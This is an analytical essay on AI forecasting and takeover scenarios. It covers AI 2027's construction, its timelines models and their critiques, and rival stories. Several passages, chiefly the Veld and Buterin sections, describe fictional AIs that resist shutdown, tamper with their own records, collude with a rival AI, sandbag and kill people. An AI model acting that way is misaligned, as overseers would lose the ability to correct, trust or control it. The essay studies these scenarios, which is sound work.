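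It is less clear how much either company would slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each of its most advanced models before using it for research on making AI more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) found this almost too small to discuss. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, it would take 26 models to delay it by a year. Amodei had called this step small and an experiment, so it would be unfair to treat it as his whole plan, but it is the only delay he quantified.

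### Knowing more and having more to gain

Unlike other forecasters, heads of AI companies see models months before the public does and know how much computation they have ordered. Amodei wrote in January that part of his confidence came from how the models due in the next few months were shaping up. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, observed that Altman's essays often hint at what OpenAI is working on. On this reading, his forecast that AI would have novel insights in 2026 partly described OpenAI's plans. Inside knowledge should help most with forecasts for the next year or so, and it helps much less with those for 2035.

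Heads of AI companies also benefit when people believe their forecasts. TechSpot noted that Altman's "few thousand days" forecast appeared while OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of his statements as more like "pitches" than attempts to think seriously about the future. Quartz likewise read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that by the time he called for slower progress in September, Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for a public share offering. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because a company that praises its own technology sounds like a propagandist.

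Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the cynical reading and saw someone close to the technology who felt obliged to describe what he expected. That could well be right, and a motive does not make a forecast false. One way to judge an author's motives is to ask what they stand to lose by a statement. Someone who writes "It could come as early as 2026" loses almost nothing if it's wrong. A company gives something up when it lets outside evaluators work inside it, and Anthropic committed to this before its rivals did. A call for everyone to slow down is harder to judge, because a shared limit hurts the leading companies less than those trying to catch up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that others would struggle to reach them.

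In 2024 Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to make money if his forecast was right, whereas a chief executive raising funds benefits as soon as investors believe him. Founding the firm is some evidence that Aschenbrenner meant what he wrote, though an investor in AI also gains when others come to share his view.

The company heads may also be sincere but unrepresentative of AI researchers. Amodei wrote that he joined the field in 2014 because he expected AI to speed up medical research, long before he had a company to promote. If only ten of a hundred researchers expected powerful AI soon, and only those ten would consider starting a company to build it, every founder would sincerely predict an early arrival even though the other ninety researchers disagreed.

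## How AI 2027 was researched and written

Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's Forecasting Initiative, wrote the first version of *AI 2027* in early 2024, with a little help from Kokotajlo, whose 2021 story had stopped at 2026. The scenario came out on 3 April 2025. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that many people said some sort of AI takeover could happen, but hardly anyone had worked out what it would look like. He also hoped a story would feel more pressing to readers than an abstract argument.

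Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after he left OpenAI. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, joined the work around mid-2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen discussed every part of the scenario together. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the main plot, Lifland concentrated on when events would happen, and Larsen did much of the later drafting. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who worked part-time, forecast the supply of computing power and the companies' security.

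Scott Alexander volunteered from October 2024 and rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit him with the fun parts of the story and themselves with the boring parts. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he took no credit for the forecast, so the quality of the writing is not evidence that the dates are right. The team put many of its numbers in footnotes and in a panel beside the story. In a footnote to the first chapter, for example, they forecast that AI agents will score 65% in mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores 70%.

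### Two drafts and two endings

The team wrote the scenario in chronological order, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, starting with the period up to mid-2025. They scrapped their first complete draft and started over. The second time, they knew where the first draft had led, so they could set up later events in the early chapters. This probably made the story more coherent, but it also made it easier to write towards a known ending.

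When Filan asked in what sense the story was realistic, Lifland said they wanted it to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On the largest questions, such as whether the AI systems would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, they tried to choose the most likely answer. They then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely.

But choosing the most likely event at every step produces a world that is too calm. Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one in two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97^24). Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises, though he knew that critics would have attacked each one as improbable.

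In the finished story, AI systems make OpenBrain's software research 50% faster by early 2026. By early 2027 they can do nearly all of the company's coding, and China steals one of its models. The systems then automate the rest of AI research and become superintelligent within the year. Staff find signs that the latest system is misaligned, someone leaks a memo about the problem to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the company carries on, and by 2030 AI systems control nearly everything and kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the company spends a few months moving to a safer method, which works, although its staff can't be sure of that at the time.

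The team considered the race ending more likely. Lifland's reasons for adding the hopeful one included showing which decisions separated success from failure and avoiding the impression that they were more certain than they were. They also spent some time on a version in which people win without needing alignment to be solvable in a few months, but they couldn't write a realistic one because it needed too much cooperation between countries that were racing each other. Their failure doesn't prove that no such outcome is possible, but it does show that their hopeful ending relied on alignment being solvable in a few months. That ending resembles the "easy mode" that Kokotajlo had criticised in the Future of Life Institute's contest, except that the team openly called its technical assumptions optimistic.

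### Players and reviewers

The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, each takes four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers, and journalists. The range of players partly addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about characters who behave like effective altruists, since a congressional staffer is well placed to notice when a fictional president thinks like an AI safety researcher.

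The exercise starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any of its engineers and China has stolen a copy. The project chose this moment because it was the last that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, governments would consider extreme moves, and the players decide which ones the governments make.

Most games end with superintelligence. All of them have involved cyberattacks, some an invasion of Taiwan, and a few a third world war. These frequencies are not real-world probabilities, because the players start from the team's assumptions, such as that coding is already automated and the theft has happened. Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that the games usually include one leading company and a handful of close followers, because he expects large data centres to give the leaders a growing advantage.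 A reader who expected many competing AI systems, with different goals and of different sizes, would want the game set up differently.

More than 100 people commented on drafts. Those who agreed to be named include Cotra, Karnofsky, Shulman, Ngo and Shlegeris, several of whom had written or argued about earlier takeover stories. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about the current approach to AI, is also named, though being named did not mean endorsing the story. After publication the project offered $100 for each error readers found, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and prizes for rival scenarios.

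### The five supplements

Each of the five supplements supports a different part of the story.

| Supplement | What it estimates | How | What depends on it in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | When AI will code better than a company's best engineer, and much faster and more cheaply | Extends trends in the tasks AI can do | AI takes over coding in March 2027 |
| Takeoff | How long it takes to get from there to superintelligence | Estimates how long people would need, then how much AI speeds up the work | The milestones of August to December 2027 |
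| Compute | How many AI chips will exist and who will use them | Adds up chip production and companies' spending | The size of the training runs and the number of AI researchers |
| AI goals | What an AI trained in this way would want | Compares six hypotheses | The AI systems turn against people |
| Security | How well companies can protect their models and methods | Grades companies on a scale of attackers they can stop | China steals a model in early 2027 |

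Dean did most of the work on computing early, and the team built the story on his figures. His *Compute Forecast* (2025) starts from a world stock equivalent to 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in March 2025. He expected chips to improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and production to grow by a factor of 1.65, which together multiply the stock by about 2.25 a year and bring it to 100 million by the end of 2027. He expected growth to be limited by the assembly of chips with their memory and by the supply of that memory. He also expected the leading company's share to rise from about 5% to 20%. Combined with the tenfold growth in the stock, this would give that company about 40 times as much computing.

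Dean marked which parts of his forecast depended on the story. His estimates of chip production and ownership are largely independent of it, so a reader who doubts the intelligence explosion can still use them. His estimates of how a company would use its chips assume the rapid progress of *AI 2027*. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a later scenario, draws heavily on his projections.

The supplement on goals also came before the corresponding part of the plot. The team didn't know what their AI would want, so they wrote down the possibilities and chose one. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes Agent-3, an AI that is trained much as Cotra had imagined for Alex and thinks in a form people can't read. It might adopt the goals its developers wrote down, the goals they really intended, a distorted version of either, or the pursuit of reward itself. It might also want things that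 were merely useful during training, such as knowledge, power and resources. A sixth category covers everything else, including goals absorbed from human writing.

Kokotajlo gave arguments against each. If Agent-3 cared about anything except reward, for instance, training might correct it whenever it passed up a reward. But people and organisations are rewarded all the time without becoming obsessed with reward, except perhaps in cases like drug addiction. In the story, the AI pursues the useful things for their own sake, an outcome Lifland recalled giving only about 10% or 20%. Several of the alternatives would also be dangerous, so the chance of this goal is not the same as the chance of a takeover.

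AI Futures Project's *Security Forecast* applies RAND's five security levels separately to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and to the ideas behind it. A company meets a given level for weights if it can reliably stop attackers of the corresponding strength from stealing them in under two months. The separation matters for the plot because a rival that steals the weights can run the model at once, while one that steals only the ideas still has to train its own.

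The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and had less influence. The team had chosen 2027 before it had the published calculation that supports that year. Lifland said the forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning, although the takeoff forecast did affect the spacing of some milestones. Moving the story to 2028, or making the takeoff twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting.

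### From fifteen minutes to December 2027

The calculation starts with the 80% time horizon, a measure METR had published shortly before. It is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) extrapolate this measure to a "superhuman coder". By their definition, a company could use 5% of its computing to run 30 of these agents for each of its research engineers, and each agent would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

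Their computer model runs thousands of simulations with different values, but the main logic is visible if one takes only the middle value of each of Lifland's estimates:

1. In March 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.
2. A superhuman coder needs a horizon of 10 working years, or 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times as long, or about 16.3 doublings.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so all of them take about 37 months.
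4. Making the system fast and cheap enough adds 4 months, for a total of 41.
5. AI increasingly helps with the research. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and the model attributes half of AI progress to algorithms. If this help grows exponentially from about 10% in 2025, the 41 months shrink to about 27.
6. Companies have their best models about a month before the public does, which leaves 25 or 26 months and gives a date of about April 2027.

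The story's date is March 2027. But the third step assumes that the doublings speed up even without AI's help, and Lifland gave that only a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to each doubling taking a constant 4.5 months without AI's help, and 10% to the doublings slowing down. With a constant doubling time, the same calculation gives April 2029, about two years later.

The next part, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), starts from March 2027. It estimates how long people would need for each later step without AI help or additional computing, and then how much faster the work would go with AI. In the table, the speed-up rises exponentially during each step.

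| Step | People alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | About 5 months | August 2027 |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | About 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | About 2 months | December 2027 |

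On these figures, AI does 118 years of human research in about ten months and finishes around January 2028, a month later than in the story.

The first speed-up, a factor of five, is based on guesses. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide which to run next. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied several smaller gains, such as concentrating the company's chips on one project at a time (1.5 to 3 times), running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2) and wasting less computing power on faulty ones (1.2 to 2). They reduced the product slightly because copies of one AI share its blind spots, which gave 5.8, and settled on 5.

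When Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for the superhuman AI researcher, they got a speed-up of 417, which they thought was too high. They used 25 instead, because two methods based on surveys gave 24 and 26. These surveys included an informal Twitter poll with 185 answers, a poll of six AI safety researchers, and the opinions of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted that the first method's failure here was a reason to suspect that its earlier answer of 5 was also too high. If every speed-up in the table were half as large, the ten months would become about twenty, and superintelligence would arrive in late 2028.

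The 19 years follow from an assumption about diminishing returns. AI 2027 assumes that about 10 years of human research would produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that 5 more would produce one as good as its best, which increases the total by 50%. It defines the next milestone as a jump twice as large, so the total has to grow by 50% twice more, from 15 years to 22.5 and then to about 34, which is another 19 years. If matching the best researcher had needed 10 extra years instead of 5, the same method would give 60 years.

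Kokotajlo and Lifland were open about how uncertain this was. Their 80% interval for how long the last step would take without AI's help runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even if a superhuman coder exists in March 2027, their interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, with a median of April 2028. Lifland also argued that an early start makes a fast takeoff more likely, because if AI learns to code with less computing and research than expected, it will probably need less for the later steps too.

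### The year in the title

When work on the project began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for superhuman AI. In 2024 he thought AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks that require planning and correcting mistakes, and that companies had hardly begun to train them for these. He also couldn't find a benchmark that would still be unsolved after 2027 if its trend continued. By publication his median had moved to 2028. Alexander said the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change".

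In both of Lifland's forecasts, the modal year came before the median because research can take decades longer than expected but, when the expected date is only a few years away, can finish only a few years early. His time-horizon forecast for a superhuman coder had a median of August 2027, an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039, and a modal year of 2026. His other forecast had a median of December 2028 and a modal year of 2027.

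Lifland and Jurkovic also allowed for factors outside their models, such as wars and economic trouble. Lifland's overall median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was then 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined median of 2033. FutureSearch wrote in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that such outside factors added about a year to its estimate, because governments might intervene, a leading company might stumble, or companies might not make superhuman coders their first priority.

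All these later dates were public on the day the story came out, but the title included a year and the opening called the scenario "our best guess". On the same day, Alexander suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that four out of five possible futures would move more slowly. The two descriptions can both be true if "best guess" refers to the course of events and the percentile to their speed, but a reader who saw only "best guess" could easily take 2027 for a firm prediction. On 22 November 2025 the team added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", in which they wrote that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive and that 2027 had been their modal year, not their median.

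### titotal's criticism of the model

Some critics accused the team of relying too heavily on extending straight lines on graphs. The AI Futures Project replied in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that a straight line was still a great place to start. The most detailed criticism was about where the team had departed from straight lines. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* was published on 19 June 2025 by titotal (2025), a computational physicist who has some knowledge of AI but does not claim to be an expert in it. The article deals only with the timelines model, which has about 300 lines of code, and praises the team for being open to criticism.

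It mainly criticized the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take only 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 whatever its starting point. Starting with an AI that could do only one-second tasks in March 2025, instead of 15-minute ones, would make the initial horizon 900 times shorter but delay a horizon of 10 working years by only about five months. Soon after publication, a reader named Peter Johnson had also found that the starting point made surprisingly little difference. Lifland at first defended the model, then agreed that it behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short.

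Lifland defends the curve by arguing that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which doublings at a constant pace can never produce, so the doublings must speed up at some point. He also finds it intuitive that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. This argument may well be right, but it doesn't show that the curve had begun to bend by 2025 or that 10% was the right rate. Lifland told Filan that the shape of the curve was very hard to set and perhaps the biggest limitation of the method. He also expected AI's success rate to fall less steeply with task length as the bend approached, which did not seem to be happening yet.

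titotal also objected that even the version with constant doublings wasn't really constant, because AI's help with research speeds it up. The team's second method fared no better. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and asks when AI will reach a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of attempts by people. A curve fitted to past scores put this in 2026, but the curve needs a maximum score, which the team had to guess. The method then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between RE-Bench and real work, such as handling large bodies of code and working without a score to check against. Lifland's middle estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and FutureSearch's to about 75.

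Another critic, in *Comments on AI 2027*, thought such lists of gaps unreliable because people usually discover more after AI has closed the first ones. One reply was that earlier benchmarks had been much more obviously far from real work. Lifland and Jurkovic did allow 3 to 5.5 months for gaps they hadn't thought of, while FutureSearch allowed almost 15 months.

The team accepted several of titotal's points. It apologised for a graph on Twitter that didn't represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, and it dropped one argument for faster doublings. It agreed that its RE-Bench forecast fitted poorly with its time-horizon forecast and that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out. It argued that guessing the maximum score was better than not fitting a curve at all, and it still considered the model the least bad available. titotal wanted a model to have a strong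 theoretical basis or a good record against data before anyone based decisions on it.

Other readers disagreed about how much this mattered. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed the criticism but argued that in several places it demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praised titotal's findings but argued that an imperfect model could still be useful. The response came from someone who had already set the probability of self-accelerating doublings to about zero in private experiments with the code.

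People have to plan for AI with some date in mind, and a poor model whose assumptions are visible is easier to correct than a private hunch. But a simulation can make a guess look like a measurement. Lifland said that building the model helped move his AGI forecast from the mid-2030s to about 2031, so the model's flaws may have affected what at least one author believed as well as how the team defended the story.

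### What the team changed

Lifland had already revised the model in an update dated 7 May 2025, largely because of Johnson's comments. He improved its treatment of diminishing returns, made faster doublings less likely at first and more likely later, and allowed for more uncertainty. The median arrival date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 by the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 by the second. The change to diminishing returns accounted for 13 of the 18 months added by the first method. titotal thought the new version answered some objections but left most unanswered.

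In December 2025 AI 2027 added notes to its old supplements, saying that they relied substantially on intuitive judgement and disclosing a programming error in how AI's help with research grew over time. If AI made algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the figure halfway through should have been about 1.9, but the program used about 3.1. The error made the superhuman coder arrive about nine months too early in the forecast.

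At the end of that month, a single new model replaced the separate timelines and takeoff forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides it into three stages: AI automates coding, then the judgement needed to choose good experiments, and then an intelligence explosion follows. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. A large part of the difference comes from expecting less help from AI before then.

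The new model makes the time horizon depend on "effective compute" instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If investment slows around 2030, the progress projected by the new model slows too.

Lifland kept the bent curve that titotal had attacked and raised the probability he gives it from 45% to about 90%, but he now allows for a wide range of shapes. In a mild version, each doubling takes 99% as much additional effective compute as the one before, so the curve hardly differs from a constant rate for many years. To choose the shape, he wrote down how hard he thought various increases in task length would be, without knowing what his answers would imply for the curve. He then adjusted the curve slightly to fit past data. This makes it harder to choose a shape because of the date it produces, though the difficulty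 estimates are still his own.

A further revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in the story. It accounts for developers' need to train a new model before they can benefit from better software, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. In *AI 2027*, three such steps happen between August and December.

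## Scenarios written after AI 2027

Much of the criticism of *AI 2027* was about how soon powerful AI would arrive, and the team responded by revising its models. Other objections were to the plot, and would apply even if the date were right. In 2025 and early 2026, different writers argued that AI might spread through the economy slowly, that people might have strong AI of their own for defence, that several companies might stay level with each other, or that the person in charge of the AI might be the danger. Some of them made their case by writing stories.

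The AI Futures Project had offered prizes for rival scenarios, but there is little sign that anyone won. No post title on its blog up to 27 January 2026, almost ten months after AI 2027 came out, mentions a winner, although the project could have paid someone without announcing it in a separate post. The project did publish two alternative stories, by Alex Kastner in October 2025 and Steven Veld in January 2026. Both wrote them with the project's help during MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, so they weren't outside entries.

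### How quickly AI changes the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. The essay sets out a worldview and has no dated events. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a comparison of the two texts, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recent progress is transformative but are more skeptical than the *AI 2027* team about extrapolating from it to a runaway superintelligence.

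*AI as Normal Technology* argues that the effects of AI depend on diffusion, the process by which people and organisations take up a technology. In slides on the paper, Narayanan divides the path from research to widespread use into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then try the products, for example by making simple apps, and finally people adapt to what has become possible. He stresses the gap between models and products, because a model's test scores don't show whether a product is useful.

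Hospitals could take a long time to adopt AI, even a model that passes every medical exam. A company first has to turn the model into a product. The hospital then has to test the product, settle who is liable for its mistakes, train staff and rearrange their work. A more capable model might shorten some of these steps, but it can't speed up decisions that have to wait for a hospital board meeting.

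Scott Alexander replied for the *AI 2027* team in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict "speed limits" apply to AI progress, and that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it without aligning it.

Slow diffusion and a limit on the speed of research would undermine different parts of *AI 2027*. Until the end of 2027, AI has to spread through only one company, OpenBrain, whose staff are eager to use it, so cautious hospitals and banks don't delay the story. Slow diffusion becomes important later, when AI systems have to gain control of factories and armies. A limit on research speed would matter immediately, because the story depends on AI making research first 5 and eventually 2,000 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest when it combines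 the two theses, because a limit on research would stretch the takeoff to years and slow adoption would give people time to notice what is going wrong.

A later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between the view that AI is a normal technology and *AI 2027*. The disagreement is mostly about whether advances in AI research speed up further advances, and that question has no natural halfway point. If one person expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 and another expects none, neither would see an explosion in 2045 as a compromise.

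The two sides still agreed on some things, and in November 2025 they published a joint text in the magazine Asterisk. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) first states where they differ. The *AI 2027* team expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual growth, as with earlier technologies. An AI-generated abstract of the text lists the shared conclusions, which include that alignment remains unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself, that developers should be transparent and accept independent audits, and that nobody should let AI improve itself unmonitored. These measures would be a fairly small burden if AI turns out to be a normal technology and could matter enormously if it doesn't,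 which probably explains why people with such different expectations could endorse them. A long halt to AI development would be much harder to agree on, because it would sacrifice large benefits if AI is a normal technology.

### Disaster without clever machines

titotal, who had taken apart the *AI 2027* timelines model, also wrote a disaster story. In *Slopworld 2035*, the AI that ruins humanity is less intelligent than people. Hype, overconfidence, greed and contempt for expertise lead people to hand it work it can't do well. The story begins with a corporation buying a small architecture firm, which declines, and it ends in nuclear war.

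titotal considers the story very unlikely, but thinks it has a clear advantage over the usual ones. It needs no intelligence explosion and no AI with secret plans, only more of some habits people already have, and a separate part of the essay gives sources for the present-day trends behind the plot. A reader who is sure that superintelligence is impossible can dismiss *AI 2027* but would still have to take this story seriously.

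The story is hard to make plausible because bad work is easier to notice than good work with a hidden purpose. If AI-designed buildings leak, customers complain, and a rival that employs architects gains business. The story therefore needs a reason why people don't go back to human work, much as Clarke needed reasons why the world in Part I of Christiano's failure story couldn't change course. Competition might not be that reason, because mediocre AI is a weaker competitor. It could still win where buyers care mainly about price or can't judge quality until years later.

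### Would defenders have strong AI too?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted the dates of *AI 2027* for the sake of argument, though he expected powerful AI later. He noted that the length of the tasks AI can do had been doubling about every seven months, and that at this rate it would reach the length of a human career in the mid-2030s. That date is right if one starts from tasks of about an hour in early 2025, since a career of 80,000 hours is 16.3 doublings away, or nine and a half years.

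In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's abilities stay about the same, although the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

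In the race ending, the AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin responded with a rough calculation of how much defences might reduce transmission. He multiplied a factor of 4 for cleaner indoor air, 3 for immediate warning of infection and 1.5 for better immune defences to get 18. He gave a range of 10 to 20 and thought this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring this to one or below, so outbreaks would stop growing, but a 10-fold reduction would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and they would still grow. His claim about measles therefore holds only towards the top of his range. An AI might also design something more infectious, although Buterin thought the defences could become much better than his figures.

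He did not expect people to win such a war cleanly, and his argument doesn't require it. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose from an attack that partly fails. Suppose it expects to get 80% of what it wants by leaving people alone, everything if it attacks and wins, and nothing if it attacks and loses. Attacking then makes sense only if its chance of winning is above 80%. Defences that lower that chance from 99% to 70% would still leave most people dead if the AI attacked, but they would give it a good reason not to attack.

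Buterin named three conditions for all this. Local authorities must run physical security without all depending on the same AI. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must be unable to persuade people that they don't need defences. He acknowledged that his view departs most from common opinion on the hacking condition. He argued that if good tools for finding flaws are available to everyone, developers will find the flaws before they release their software, so defence wins in the end. He added that if a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than it is in *AI 2027*. Against persuasion, he wanted people to have AI running on their own devices to analyse what a more powerful system tells them.

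If he is right, helping one careful company get far ahead is dangerous, because it leaves no rivals able to resist if that company's AI turns out to be misaligned. He therefore favoured spreading AI abilities more widely and worried about the assumption that open models are bad. He still thought slowing down was good, and suggested a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

### Where Kokotajlo disagreed

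Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, shared Buterin's worry about a single dominant AI, agreed that hostility to open models becomes riskier, and thought that reality would be messier than the story. But in the story's race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. A personal AI that protects its owner from a misaligned superintelligence would itself have to be aligned, so the defense Buterin describes requires an ability that people in the story lack.

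Kokotajlo also expected the leading AI to prevent rivals from appearing, through mergers or better products. People would then have to rely on that AI for defences against it. He thought that even a well-meaning rival six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson, a researcher who took part in the discussion, replied that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a six-month delay would matter much less than in a race between programs.

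Davidson then suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, and that OpenAI would probably not be carrying out the best ones. The public hasn't concluded from this that the company is evil, he argued, because there is always an innocent explanation. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the comparison was unfair, since a company's entire staff has far more control over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in a different position, but he had imagined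 leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees.

The argument therefore depends a good deal on how suspicious people are before anything has gone wrong. Yudkowsky was pessimistic in the same discussion. He asked why, if defensive AI reliably stayed ahead, there was no AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version: a page on defensive technology that people could start building at once, a page on where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and up to three pages on how people survive until about 2035. He predicted that writing it would expose the problems. For example, someone would have to build the protective AI, and by the time anyone could, the leading AI might already be working against them. shanzson, a reader inspired by Buterin, took up the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*. The challenge is useful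 because each of Buterin's defences is plausible, but getting them all in place before 2030 is hard. Still, defence could work even if nobody manages to write the story.

### Three companies a month apart

Whether defenders have strong AI depends largely on how many companies are near the frontier. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) divides futures into those where one system controls everything and those where many systems of similar power coexist for a long time. It places *AI 2027* in the first group because OpenBrain's AI either takes over alone or merges with its Chinese rival.

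Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) starts from the other assumption. He made two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind it at the start of 2027, and OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. He kept the original dates so that readers could see the effect of these changes.

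Competition pushes the companies to sell their best systems early. One of NeuroMorph's systems removes a safety check from a hospital's software to make it faster, and four patients die. The public is already angry about unemployment, so when a memo about Agent-4 leaks, the government orders Agent-4 and Elaris's system, Elara-3, to examine each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but the president judges that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and shuts it down.

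By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has allied itself with China's leading AI, Deep-2. It offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. In December 2027, with the world close to war, the two misaligned systems propose a deal to Elara-3. People keep the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, Deep-2 takes half, and Agent-4 takes a quarter. All three design a new AI to enforce the agreement.

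The terms are surprising because Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three quarters of the universe, though a few weeks earlier they had put their chance of taking over at only 10%. If they cared only about their expected share, anything above a tenth would have been better than fighting. Elara-3 has to prefer a guaranteed quarter to a roughly 90% chance of everything after a terrible war. Veld explains that Elara-3 hates the destruction and is as risk-averse as the people it represents. This is defensible, since a quarter of the universe is more than anyone knows how to use, but a government that cared more about winning would have bargained much harder.

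Veld thinks the main effects of a close race are that companies become more reluctant to slow down, powerful systems reach the market sooner, and AI becomes more varied. He is unsure whether variety helps. To use invented numbers, if each company has a 20% chance of aligning its AI, going from one company to three independent ones raises the chance of at least one aligned system from 20% to 49%, but it also raises the chance of at least one misaligned system from 80% to over 99%. The companies may not be independent, either. Abram Demski, discussing Buterin's reply, had pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data.

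The story doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the government somewhat more competent and AI better at persuasion. He admitted that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the project, so the good outcome could come from that optimism as much as from the extra companies.

He described the events as what he thought most likely, except for the outcome of the final treaty. He couldn't say whether it was more likely to hold or collapse, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out. He had tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and was surprised to end up close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He wondered whether the similarity showed something real about the situation or only a lack of imagination, since he had borrowed the enforcing AI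 from that story.

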